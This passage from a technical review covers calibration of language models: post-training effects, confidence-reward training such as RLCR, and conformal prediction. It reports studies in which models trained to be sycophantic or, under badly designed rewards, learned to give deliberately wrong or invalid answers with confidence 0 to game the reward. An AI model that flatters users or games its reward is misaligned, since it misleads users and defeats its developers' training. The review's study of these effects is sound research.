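| Olmo 2 7B | 62% | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 |
| Mistral-7B | 63% | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 |

Temperature scaling removed only about half of the error, so post-training did more than scale up all the logits by the same factor. Xiao and colleagues picked these models partly for their poor calibration, so the models are not a typical sample. They left out Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, which was fairly well calibrated in their tests.

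### Training on checkable answers

For mathematics and programming, developers can replace human judgements with an automatic check. A common method, GRPO, samples a group of responses to each question and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average.

Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in this way on mathematics problems and tracked its calibration on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, with eight attempts at each. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so the model was almost equally confident in every response, right or wrong.

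The overconfidence error is a version of ECE that counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy. Ordinary ECE can fall during such training simply because the model gets more answers right. The overconfidence error rose from 0.312 to 0.362 even though the model's reasoning became more accurate. Most of that error was there from the start, which is unsurprising because Qwen3-8B had already been post-trained.

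The result agrees with the theory only loosely. The proof concerns the probability of a complete response, and a written solution has so many tokens that its probability is normally tiny. The average confidence of 0.88 must therefore have been measured some other way. The experiment also tested only one model on a small set of problems.

### A reward for agreeing with the user

Reward training does not always measurably harm calibration. In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) tried to cause such harm in Qwen3-8B by rewarding sycophancy, which means agreeing with users even when they are wrong. Each prompt contained a wrong answer. The model received a reward of 1 for agreeing with it, −1 for contradicting it and 0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for confident wording. For comparison, Sahoo fine-tuned another copy on correct answers to trivia questions.

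| Version of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | 95% interval for ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.6% | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 |
| Rewarded for sycophancy | 54.9% | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 |

The rise of 0.006 over the starting model was not statistically significant (p = 0.38), nor was the difference from the version fine-tuned on correct answers (p = 0.41). The paper's title is therefore much stronger than its result. The error that remained after matrix scaling, which Sahoo also points to, doesn't show lasting damage from the reward either. It was 0.042 for the sycophantic model and 0.037 for the one fine-tuned on correct answers, but the starting model had the highest, at 0.060.

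There are two reasons to expect a small effect here. Sahoo rewarded the model for its replies to a planted wrong answer, but measured the probabilities of the letters A to D on exam questions without one. Training was also short, at 750 steps. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the optimal distribution would multiply the odds of agreeing over contradicting by e²⁰, or nearly 500 million. A model that has moved only slightly from its starting point is far from that distribution, so the formula for the optimum is little help in predicting how much a short training run will change the model.

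### Supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes log loss on example answers, so it can preserve or even improve calibration. But this loss measures agreement with the examples. If another model wrote them, the loss is lowest when the trained model gives each answer as often as that other model does, including the wrong answers. For the trained model's probabilities to reflect more than the other model's habits, the labels must record what actually happened or what is actually true.

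Schwager, Münker and colleagues (2026) used labels of this kind in *Evaluating Token Probabilities as Confidence Estimators in Human Behavior Simulations*. They asked models to predict whether a user would like or dislike a comment on RTL.lu, a Luxembourgish news site, based on that user's earlier reactions. They fine-tuned two instruction-tuned Ministral 3 models, with 3 and 8 billion parameters, in a single pass over 57,185 cases. The 13,759 test cases came from other users.

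| Model | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the user's earlier reactions that were likes | 59.0% | 0.0642 | 0.63 |
| Ministral 3B before fine-tuning | 49.1% | 0.1650 | 0.65 |
| Ministral 3B after fine-tuning | 70.9% | 0.0087 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B before fine-tuning | 53.6% | 0.2004 | 0.72 |
| Ministral 8B after fine-tuning | 75.8% | 0.0056 | 0.66 |

Before fine-tuning, both models did worse than counting the user's earlier likes, and the larger one was more accurate but less well calibrated. After fine-tuning, the larger model had an ECE of 0.0056. With two labels, the confidence is always at least 0.5, so only five of the ten bins contain cases. If the cases were spread evenly over those five, a perfectly calibrated model would have a binned ECE of about 0.006 by chance alone, so the larger model's ECE is no clear sign of miscalibration.

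This is close to the ideal case for a proper loss, with many examples, one pass over them, and test data from the same source. Schwager and colleagues did not measure the model's calibration on other tasks.

The outcome is less certain when training makes repeated passes over few examples. The fine-tuning that repaired the DPO models went through its 3,000 questions five times, with a log loss on only the letter of the correct answer. When Xiao and colleagues extended the loss to the words of the question, accuracy rose to 90%, but calibration was poor. Adding a calibration penalty to the extended loss gave the three DPO models accuracies of 83–85% and an ECE of 0.090–0.099. On science questions from a different source, these models were about as accurate as those fine-tuned on the letter alone, so most of the extra accuracy was specific to the three collections.

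Xiao and colleagues explain the poor calibration with a critical accuracy, above which a model cannot be perfectly calibrated. They define this threshold as the highest accuracy that any perfectly calibrated model of the same kind can reach, so the claim is true by definition. But a correction after training can replace each confidence with the observed rate of right answers at that confidence level without changing the chosen answers, provided each rate is above one in four, the rate expected from blind guessing. High accuracy therefore does not in itself prevent confidence calibration. Overfitting seems a simpler explanation, since a large model can memorize much of a small training set in five passes.

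### How often current models guess

Rewarding only right answers also discourages a model from admitting that it doesn't know. A wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0, so even a guess with a 5% chance of being right earns more on average than admitting ignorance. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes this as a key limitation of training on checkable answers, and some researchers have added a proper score to the reward to remove it. Following Kalai and colleagues, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that most benchmarks also encourage guessing in this way.

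One benchmark that does penalize wrong guesses is Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual knowledge from an independent testing firm. Among other results, it gives a "hallucination rate", defined as

wrong answers / (wrong answers + partly right answers + questions not attempted).

This is the share of questions a model answered wrongly, among those it did not get right. On the current version of the benchmark, launched in October 2026, the lowest rates are 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. Other models guess far more often, although the rate can change quickly from one model to its successor. In September, before the benchmark's update, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

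The hallucination rate is computed without using the model's probabilities, so it doesn't measure calibration. It depends on when a model answers rather than declines, and even a perfectly calibrated model can have a very high rate. The benchmark's main score adds a point for each right answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and ignores refusals, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one half. Suppose a model has a confidence of 0.6 on each of 100 questions and is right on 60 of them. It is perfectly calibrated, and it scores 20 points by answering them all, compared with zero if it declines them all. But its hallucination rate is 100%, because it got 40 questions wrong and declined none.

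An overconfident model can also have a low hallucination rate. Suppose another model declines 50 of the 100 questions and answers the rest with a confidence of 0.99, but gets only 40 of those 50 right. Its hallucination rate is 10/60, or about 17%, although its confidence is 19 points higher than its accuracy on the questions it answers.

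## Training language models to state calibrated confidence

Rewarding a model only for right answers encourages it to guess confidently. Developers can change this incentive by having the model write its confidence after its answer, as a number between 0 and 1, and making part of the reward depend on that number. The model generates this confidence as text, rather than having it computed from its logits.

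### Rewarding correctness and confidence together

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, use the reward

z − (q − z)²,

where q is the stated confidence and z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. They call training with this reward RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q².

Suppose an answer is right with probability p. By the earlier formula for expected squared loss, the expected reward is

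p − (q − p)² − p(1 − p) = p² − (q − p)².

The best confidence for any answer is therefore q = p, which gives an average reward of p². Since p² rises with p, the model maximizes its average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. If one answer has a 0.7 chance of being right and another has a 0.3 chance, stating those chances as confidences gives average rewards of 0.49 and 0.09. Stating a confidence of 1 for the better answer would give only 0.40.

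### Results on trivia and mathematics

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a base model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two different paragraphs. They gave the model eight paragraphs with each question, but for two thirds of the questions they left out one or both of the relevant paragraphs, so the model often had to guess. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and its confidence in the answer.

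They then tested it on new HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs present, and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics. For comparison, they trained the same model with a reward for correctness only. They also trained a second 7-billion-parameter model as a classifier to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other datasets | ECE, other datasets |
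|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model rewarded only for correctness stated a confidence near 1 almost every time, so its ECE was close to its error rate. RLCR removed nearly all of this calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. In a second experiment, with 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR lowered the ECE on mathematics from 0.26 to 0.10, and the classifier also reached 0.10.

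Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model rewarded for correctness lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR helped Qwen3-8B less, lowering its ECE on HotpotQA from 0.36 to 0.23.

### When a deliberately wrong answer pays

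The reward must include the correctness term. With the squared-loss penalty alone, a model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer that is certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model with only this penalty, it gave empty or trivial answers and its accuracy fell to zero.

Even with the correctness term, not every proper loss is safe. If log loss replaces squared loss, an honest answer earns

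p + p · ln p + (1 − p) · ln(1 − p)

on average, which is negative for p between 0 and about 0.65. Doubling the squared-loss penalty causes the same problem for p below 0.5:

| Chance of being right, stated honestly | RLCR | Squared-loss penalty doubled | Log-loss penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (deliberately wrong) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
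| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

Giving log loss a smaller weight does not fully solve the problem. The loss on a right answer grows without limit as its stated confidence approaches 0, so at low enough confidence a wrong answer still gets a higher reward than a right one.

*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a general condition for when a reward doesn't favor less likely answers. Let f(q) be the reward for a right answer stated with confidence q and g(q) the reward for a wrong one, and suppose that the expected reward, p · f(q) + (1 − p) · g(q), is always highest at q = p. As p increases, the expected reward for honesty changes at the rate f(p) − g(p), because a small change in q has almost no effect on the expected reward near its maximum. Since f rises with q and g falls, this difference is smallest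 at the lowest confidence. The model therefore never gains by choosing a less likely answer if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one at the lowest confidence. RLCR meets this condition, since both earn 0 at confidence 0. With the doubled penalty, a right answer stated with confidence 0 earns −1 and a wrong one earns 0, so the condition fails.

They also connect such rewards to exams that penalize wrong answers. Suppose an exam gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for no answer and −t/(1 − t) for a wrong one, so that answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above t. Stating a confidence of q amounts to answering on every exam with t below q. The RLCR reward equals the average score over these exams, weighted by 2(1 − t).

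Damani and colleagues tested the log-loss reward on a guessing game with five options, where the model could also give an invalid answer. The model trained with this reward learned to give the invalid answer with confidence 0 nearly every time, while the RLCR model was right 34.4% of the time with an ECE of 0.02. On HotpotQA, the log-loss model was still right 59.5% of the time, so they found no sign of this behaviour on realistic questions.

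Tan and colleagues did find it, in a smaller model with 3 billion parameters. The table shows its accuracy on HotpotQA questions after they removed two paragraphs at random:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Squared-loss penalty doubled | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log-loss penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
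| Log-loss penalty with weight 0.19 | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% |

With the doubled penalty, accuracy fell by a sixth on easy questions and by more than half on hard ones, as expected if the model gave up on the questions it was least likely to get right. The log-loss penalty with a weight of 0.19 is safe as long as the chance of being right is at least 1 in 203, and it caused no visible harm.

A reward that meets the condition can still lower accuracy. Training with one such reward, a mixture of squared and log loss, lowered accuracy on easy problems in another mathematics collection from 53% to 33%. Under this reward, an answer with a small chance p of being correct earns only about p²/2 on average when the model states its confidence honestly, so the reward correctly favors attempting hard problems, but only weakly.

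### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

Ma and colleagues argue that accuracy and calibration conflict when a model is trained for both together. Their proof concerns an overconfident model that tends to be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. As right answers become more common, the model's average confidence rises, although it was already too high.

However, the proof compares the new confidence with the old accuracy. Suppose a model states a confidence of 0.9 when it is right and 0.7 when it is wrong, and is right half the time. Its average confidence is 0.80, which is 0.30 above its accuracy. If it becomes right 60% of the time, its average confidence rises to 0.82, but the gap shrinks to 0.22. Shifting probability from wrong answers to right ones cannot raise the average confidence by more than it raises the accuracy, because two confidences differ by at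 most 1. So for this gap, the conflict disappears when the new confidence is compared with the new accuracy.

A better argument for separating the two rewards is that RLCR applies a single reward to the whole response, so a poorly chosen confidence also affects the training of the solution. A correct solution therefore gets little credit if the model states low confidence in it. At a confidence of 0.1, a right answer receives a reward of 0.19 and a wrong one receives −0.01.

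Ma and colleagues reward the solution only for correctness and the confidence only for being close to a target. The target is halfway between the response's correctness (0 or 1) and the share of correct answers among eight responses to the same question. On five mathematics benchmarks, Qwen3-8B reached an average accuracy of 60.8% and an ECE of 0.128 with this method, compared with 56.5% and 0.139 for RLCR. The model trained only for correctness was right 60.4% of the time, but 57.4% when it also had to state its confidence. Much of RLCR's apparent loss of accuracy may therefore come from asking the model to state its confidence.

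The separate reward is also flawed because it penalizes the absolute difference between the confidence and the target, which Tan and colleagues point out is not proper. Suppose the model is right on 60% of its responses to a question and cannot distinguish them from the wrong ones. The targets are 0.8 for right responses and 0.3 for wrong ones, so stating a confidence of 0.8 minimizes the expected penalty. If the penalty were the squared difference, the best confidence would be 0.6.

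Independent results do not show a clear trade-off between accuracy and calibration. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trained the same model on the same collection of mathematics problems. On eight mathematics benchmarks, accuracy was 64.2% with the correctness reward, 65.3% with RLCR and 64.7% with separate rewards.

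### A narrow habit of high confidence

Before such training, models seldom state low confidence. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from three models and found a stated confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of the responses. The models also stated high confidence in wrong answers. RLCR lowered the ECE of Qwen3-8B, but the model still used only a few confidence values and did not get better at giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

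Reward training can only compare confidences that the model actually states. If the model states confidence cᵢ with probability πᵢ, the slope of the expected reward with respect to that confidence's logit is

πᵢ · (expected reward for stating cᵢ − average reward).

Suppose a model answers 30% of a certain kind of question correctly, but states a confidence of 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.3 in the other 1%. Stating 0.3 would earn 0.42 more reward on average, but the slope of the expected reward is only 0.004, about 25 times smaller than if the model stated the two values equally often. In a group of eight responses, there is also a 92% chance that none states 0.3.

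Supervised training does not have this problem. If the training text contains the confidence 0.3, the log loss pushes up the logit for 0.3 with a slope of 0.99, because the model gives that value such a low probability. Wang and colleagues therefore fine-tuned the model before reward training. They sampled 50 responses per question and replaced each stated confidence with the average of the question's success rate and the response's own correctness. Because 61% of these targets were exactly 0 or 1, they selected equal numbers of examples for each confidence value. They trained the model to imitate the confidence in every response, but the reasoning only in correct ones.

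| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | Accuracy, other subjects | ECE, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | 0.344 | 45.4% | 0.469 |
| Supervised step only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 46.4% | 0.255 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 44.0% | 0.312 |
| Supervised step, then RLCR | 67.2% | 0.086 | 45.7% | 0.182 |
| Separate rewards | 64.7% | 0.122 | 44.0% | 0.324 |
| Supervised step, then separate rewards | 64.8% | 0.104 | 44.8% | 0.173 |

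In other subjects, the supervised step alone improved calibration but made confidence less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Adding RLCR after it improved both.

A similar tendency appeared when *Reaching Beyond the Mode* extended RLCR to three answers per question, each with its own confidence. On hard questions with missing information, the three answers included the right one less than 30% of the time, yet the model's confidences tended to add up to 1. The ECE of its first answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13 for a model trained to give one answer. Reward training did not remove this tendency, although the same method worked well on medical diagnoses, with an ECE of 0.01.

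### Learning to sample from a given distribution

Fine-tuning can also widen the range of answers a model gives. A language model asked for a random city often names one of the same few. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, fine-tuned 12 models on requests for one random number from a stated distribution.

One version of the training gives the model the correct probability of every next token. Suppose the answer should be 10, 15 or 20 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each digit is one token. The first digit should then be 1 with probability 0.8, and after a 1 the next digit should be 0 with probability 0.625. The other version uses ordinary log loss on numbers drawn from the distribution. It needs about ten times as many updates because each example shows only one possible outcome.

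Both versions reduced the distance between the models' samples and the requested distribution by a median factor of two to four, including for 12 kinds of distribution not in the training data. The first version also made answers in ordinary language more varied. When Baldelli and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B 100 times each for random names, cities and similar items, the share of different answers rose from 9.5% to 37.9%. But many models, especially small ones, became worse at arithmetic word problems.

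This calibrates the model to a distribution that the user asks for, and does not teach it how likely its answers are to be right. It is also an easier training problem, because the researchers know the target probabilities exactly, whereas when they train stated confidence they learn only whether each answer was right.

### How far the theorem on corrections applies

A stated confidence is the model's predicted probability that its answer is right, so the theorem linking calibration to post-processing applies to it. Post-processing the confidences does not change the answers, so it affects the RLCR reward only through the squared loss. The confidences are therefore close to calibrated if no slowly varying post-processing function would raise the expected reward by much.

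Such a correction should be easy for the model to represent, because the model writes its confidence after its reasoning and answer. To correct its semantic confidence, it would have to predict its answer in advance. But training may not find the correction. In the example with confidences of 0.95 and 0.3, a simple relabelling would greatly increase the reward, yet the gradient that training follows is almost zero. Damani and colleagues' HotpotQA training also used only about 640,000 responses, each testing a single confidence value.

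The theorem also does not guarantee that calibration carries over to new subjects. RLCR's ECE of 0.21 on the six other datasets means that, sampling error aside, a separate relabelling for each dataset could lower the average squared loss by at least 0.21², or about 0.04, compared with only 0.001 for the same bound on HotpotQA. Testing on a single new subject can also mislead. On CommonsenseQA, where every method was right about 90% of the time, the model rewarded only for correctness looked well calibrated because it stated high confidence everywhere.

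Developers could fit a relabelling for each new subject, but they would need questions from that subject with known answers. Relabelling also cannot reproduce all the benefits of RLCR. On the six other datasets, the chance that a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half, was 50% with the correctness reward and 68% with RLCR. A relabelling that keeps the confidences in the same order does not change this figure.

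## Conformal prediction: guarantees that do not depend on how the model was trained

Whether training or a later correction produces calibrated probabilities depends on the network, the data and the objective. Conformal prediction gives a guarantee that holds for any model, however badly trained. It produces a set of labels, called a prediction set, rather than a probability. The set contains the true label with a chosen frequency, such as 90%, called the coverage. The guarantee mainly requires that new cases come from the same source as a collection of cases held out from training.

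### From scores to sets

The most widely used version, split conformal prediction, needs a trained model and n labelled cases that the model has not trained on. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe the procedure:

1. Choose a score s(x, y) that is larger when label y fits input x less well. A simple choice is one minus the probability the model gives to y.
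2. Compute the score of each held-out case, using its true label.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest. If α is the acceptable share of misses, the threshold q is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new input, output every label whose score is at most q.

Suppose we have 99 held-out images and want 90% coverage. Then q is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) · 0.9 = 90. If that score is 0.85, the set contains every label with a probability of at least 0.15. An image with probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 gets one label, and an image with 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 gets three. If the model gives ten labels 0.1 each, the set is empty.

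The same steps work for numerical outcomes. If the score is the distance between the prediction and the outcome, the set is an interval that extends q to either side of the prediction.

### Why the coverage holds

The proof assumes that the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means every order is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The model was fixed before we looked at any of these cases, so their scores are exchangeable too.

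If the 99 held-out scores and the score of the new case's true label are all different, and we sort all 100 in increasing order, the new score is equally likely to be in any position. In the first 90 positions, it has at most 89 held-out scores below it, so it is below the 90th smallest held-out score and the set contains the true label. In the last ten, it has at least 90 below it, so the set misses the true label. The coverage is therefore 90/100.

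*Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) states that, in general, the coverage is b/(n + 1), where b is the position from step 3. Rounding up adds less than 1/(n + 1), so the coverage lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(n + 1). For n = 99 and a 90% target, these limits are 90% and 91%, and the coverage is exactly 90% because the position needed no rounding. Ties between scores can only raise the coverage. With fewer than nine held-out cases and the same target, b is larger than the number of cases, so the method has to output every label.

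The proof fails if the model has trained on the cases used to set the threshold. The two-class network described earlier gets every training example right but only 90% of new ones, always with a confidence of 0.993. Its scores on the training examples are all 0.007, so a threshold taken from them would allow only the top answer, and coverage would be 90% even if we had asked for 95%. About a tenth of the scores on held-out cases are 0.993, so a threshold set on those cases for a 95% target is usually 0.993. Every set then contains both labels, so the sets are valid but give no information about the input.

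### Coverage compared with calibration

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) stresses that coverage holds even if the model fits the data extremely poorly, and that the prediction sets are then large. If the scores are random numbers, for example, a 90% set for a problem with 1,000 classes contains about 900 labels chosen at random.

Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster can produce large prediction sets. If the forecaster gives a 0.4 chance of rain every day, the 90% set always contains both "rain" and "no rain". Coverage is best reported with the average set size, as calibration is with the loss.

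A model can also produce useful prediction sets while its probabilities are badly wrong, because the sets depend only on the order of the scores. With two labels and the simple score, dividing every logit by the same temperature leaves that order unchanged, so an overconfident network gives the same sets before and after temperature scaling.

Coverage is an average over inputs, so 90% coverage does not mean that a particular set has a 90% chance of being right, i.e. of containing the true label. Suppose 80% of the sets contain one label and are right 95% of the time, while the other 20% contain several labels and are right 70% of the time. The coverage is 0.8 · 0.95 + 0.2 · 0.7 = 90%, although neither kind of set is right 90% of the time. A calibrated probability is also an average over cases, but only over those with the same prediction.

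The guarantee also averages over draws of the held-out data. For a given set of 99 held-out cases, coverage on new cases is typically about 3 percentage points above or below 90%. With 999 held-out cases, the difference is typically about 1 point.

### No guarantee for each individual input

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who gives each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The doctor's ranges could have 95% coverage over all patients and still be wrong for every patient under 25, if they are right more than 95% of the time for older patients.

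The doctor would prefer 95% coverage for each patient's exact age, history and symptoms. Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution. A method that did would have to produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input that has zero probability of recurring exactly.

To see why, suppose a method guarantees 90% coverage at every input, whatever the distribution. For any distribution, input x and outcome y, we can construct a second distribution that differs only in that inputs extremely close to x always have outcome y. If this region is small enough, the held-out cases will almost certainly fall outside it, so the method receives the same data under both distributions and outputs the same set at x. That set must contain y at least 90% of the time under the second distribution, and therefore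 under the first. This holds for every y, so with 1,000 labels the set must contain at least 900 on average, no fewer than with random scores.

Barber and colleagues also studied a weaker requirement, 95% coverage within every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. We can meet it by raising overall coverage to 99.5%. Misses then make up at most 0.5% of all cases, so even if they all fall in one such group, they affect at most 5% of that group. But 99.5% intervals are usually very wide, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do essentially better for all such groups at once.

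We can guarantee coverage within groups if we choose them in advance. For separate groups, such as patients under and over 25, we compute a threshold for each from its own held-out cases, and the original proof applies within each group. For 95% coverage, each group needs at least 19 held-out cases, and many more to keep the realised coverage close to the target. As with multicalibration, the guarantee applies only to the groups we chose.

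### Adaptive sets and temperature scaling

The simple score tends to give too little coverage on hard inputs and too much on easy ones. Suppose half of all images are easy, with a predicted probability of 0.98 for one label, and half are hard, with predicted probabilities of 0.42, 0.20, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.08. If these probabilities are correct, including every label with a probability of at least 0.2 gives 90% coverage overall, but 98% on easy images and 82% on hard ones.

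Romano, Sesia and Candès proposed adaptive prediction sets in 2020 to reduce this difference. The score of a label is its probability plus the probabilities of all labels ranked above it, and the method adds labels to the set from the most probable down until their total probability reaches the threshold. In the example, reaching 0.9 takes one label on easy images and four on hard ones, which raises coverage on the hard images to 92%. If the model's probabilities were always correct, a threshold of 0.9 would give at least 90% coverage at every input. Since they are not, the method sets the threshold using held-out cases, which guarantees coverage only on average.

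Adaptive sets therefore depend on the probabilities themselves, not just on their order across labels. Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, measured how temperature scaling affects both kinds of set at a 90% coverage target. The class gap in the table is the average distance from 90% coverage, in percentage points, among the 5% of classes furthest from it. Arrows point from the value before temperature scaling to the value after.

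| Data and network | Temperature | Average size, simple | Average size, adaptive | Class gap, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 1.23 | 1.95 → 1.92 | 6.34 → 11.1 | 16.0 → 13.8 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-121 | 1.02 | 2.73 → 2.76 | 9.6 → 11.3 | 15.7 → 14.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 1.52 | 1.62 → 1.57 | 5.31 → 9.14 | 12.6 → 9.0 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 1.47 | 2.13 → 2.06 | 4.26 → 6.51 | 9.5 → 7.8 |
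| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 1.76 | 0.91 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 1.13 | 5.0 → 2.4 |

Overall coverage stayed within 0.1 points of 90% throughout, as the theorem predicts. The simple sets barely changed. On CIFAR-10 they contained fewer than one label on average, because the network was right 94.6% of the time and the method had to leave some sets empty to bring coverage down to 90%.

The adaptive sets grew, by 72% for the ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100. Dabah and Tirer explain that temperatures above 1 lower the threshold, but lower the summed probabilities on typical images even more. Suppose the threshold comes from a hard image with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, whose true label ranks third. The threshold is then 0.95, the sum of the top three. A temperature of 1.5 lowers it to 0.91. On an easier image with probabilities of 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01, the same temperature lowers the top probability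 to 0.87, so the set now needs two labels to reach the threshold instead of one.

Better calibrated probabilities therefore enlarged the adaptive sets but made their coverage more even across classes. Dabah and Tirer suggest using one temperature for the reported probabilities and choosing another for the sets, depending on whether small sets or even coverage matters more. *Aerial Image Classification in Scarce and Unconstrained Environments via Conformal Prediction* (2025) also found that temperature scaling enlarged a ResNet's adaptive sets, but coverage usually changed by less than one percentage point.

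### When calibration itself can be guaranteed

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage for any model and distribution. *Distribution-free binary classification* (Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2020) shows that a similar guarantee of calibration is possible only if the predictor's outputs come from a countable set, which excludes predictors that can output every number between 0 and 1.

One possible guarantee for a correction fitted on held-out cases is that, with probability at least 1 − α, its output is within ε of the true frequency of the outcome among cases that receive that output. Platt scaling and temperature scaling provably can't give this guarantee for every model and distribution with an ε that shrinks to zero as the number of held-out cases grows. If α is 0.1, ε must stay at 0.2 or above for these methods, however many held-out cases there are.

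The reason is similar to the one for individual inputs. Suppose every held-out prediction is different, and the labels look like fair coin flips at every level of the prediction. They may really be coin flips, so that the true frequency at each exact prediction is 0.5. But the exact prediction may also determine the label, so that the frequency at each prediction is 0 or 1. For example, the label may always be 1 at 0.700001 and always 0 at 0.700002, in a pattern with no visible order. We cannot tell these cases apart from held-out data, because each exact prediction occurs only once. Temperature scaling does not help, because it keeps different predictions different.

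Histogram binning avoids the problem by merging predictions. It uses some held-out cases to divide the predictions into B bins with about equal numbers of cases, and uses the rest to compute the frequency of the event in each bin. Every prediction in a bin is then replaced by that bin's frequency. If a bin has m cases and the variance of their labels is V, the error in its frequency is at most

√(2V · ln(3B/α) / m) + 3 · ln(3B/α) / m

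in all bins at once, with probability at least 1 − α. With ten bins of 1,000 cases each and α = 0.1, every reported probability is within about 0.07 of the true frequency. With 10,000 cases per bin, it is within about 0.02.

The drawback of this guarantee is that cases with predictions of 0.71 and 0.79 may now get the same probability. If the difference between those predictions was informative, the refinement term of the loss rises.

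The impossibility result also relies on a strict standard of calibration, which checks each exact output separately. The hidden pattern would hardly affect the smooth calibration error (smCE), because its weights vary too slowly to match the pattern. A large enough test set can still show that a temperature-scaled network has a low smCE, whatever the distribution.

### Sets of sampled answers

A language model can write too many different answers to score them all, so *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023) builds a set of answers by sampling. The method draws one answer at a time, discards it if its estimated quality is too low or it is too similar to an earlier answer, and stops once a measure of confidence in the whole set is high enough.

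The method uses held-out questions to choose the three thresholds in these rules. For each combination of thresholds, it counts the failures, which are questions whose set contains no acceptable answer. It accepts the combination only if so few failures would be unlikely when the true failure rate is above the limit. For example, with 100 held-out questions and a limit of 10%, a single combination passes at the 5% level if it fails on at most four questions. Testing many combinations requires a stricter standard for each.

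The resulting guarantee is that, with probability at least 95% over the choice of held-out questions, at least 90% of new questions get a set containing an acceptable answer. Unlike ordinary split conformal prediction, this limits the risk of an unlucky held-out sample.

Quach and colleagues tested the method on chest X-ray reports, news summaries and trivia questions, with up to 20 samples per question. The average failure rate never exceeded the limit. On trivia, using the model's probabilities to decide when to stop sampling gave sets less than half as large as those from always drawing a fixed number of answers. But if the model rarely finds an acceptable answer in 20 attempts, no thresholds can meet a strict limit, and the method has to abstain.

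### Removing doubtful claims

Users usually want one answer rather than a set. In *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, Mohri and Hashimoto (2024) split an answer into separate claims, score each claim by how likely it seems to be true, and remove those below a threshold. For each held-out question, they find the lowest threshold that removes every false claim. They sort these thresholds and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as before. By the same argument about ranks, the filtered answer to a new question contains no false claims with probability at least 1 − α.

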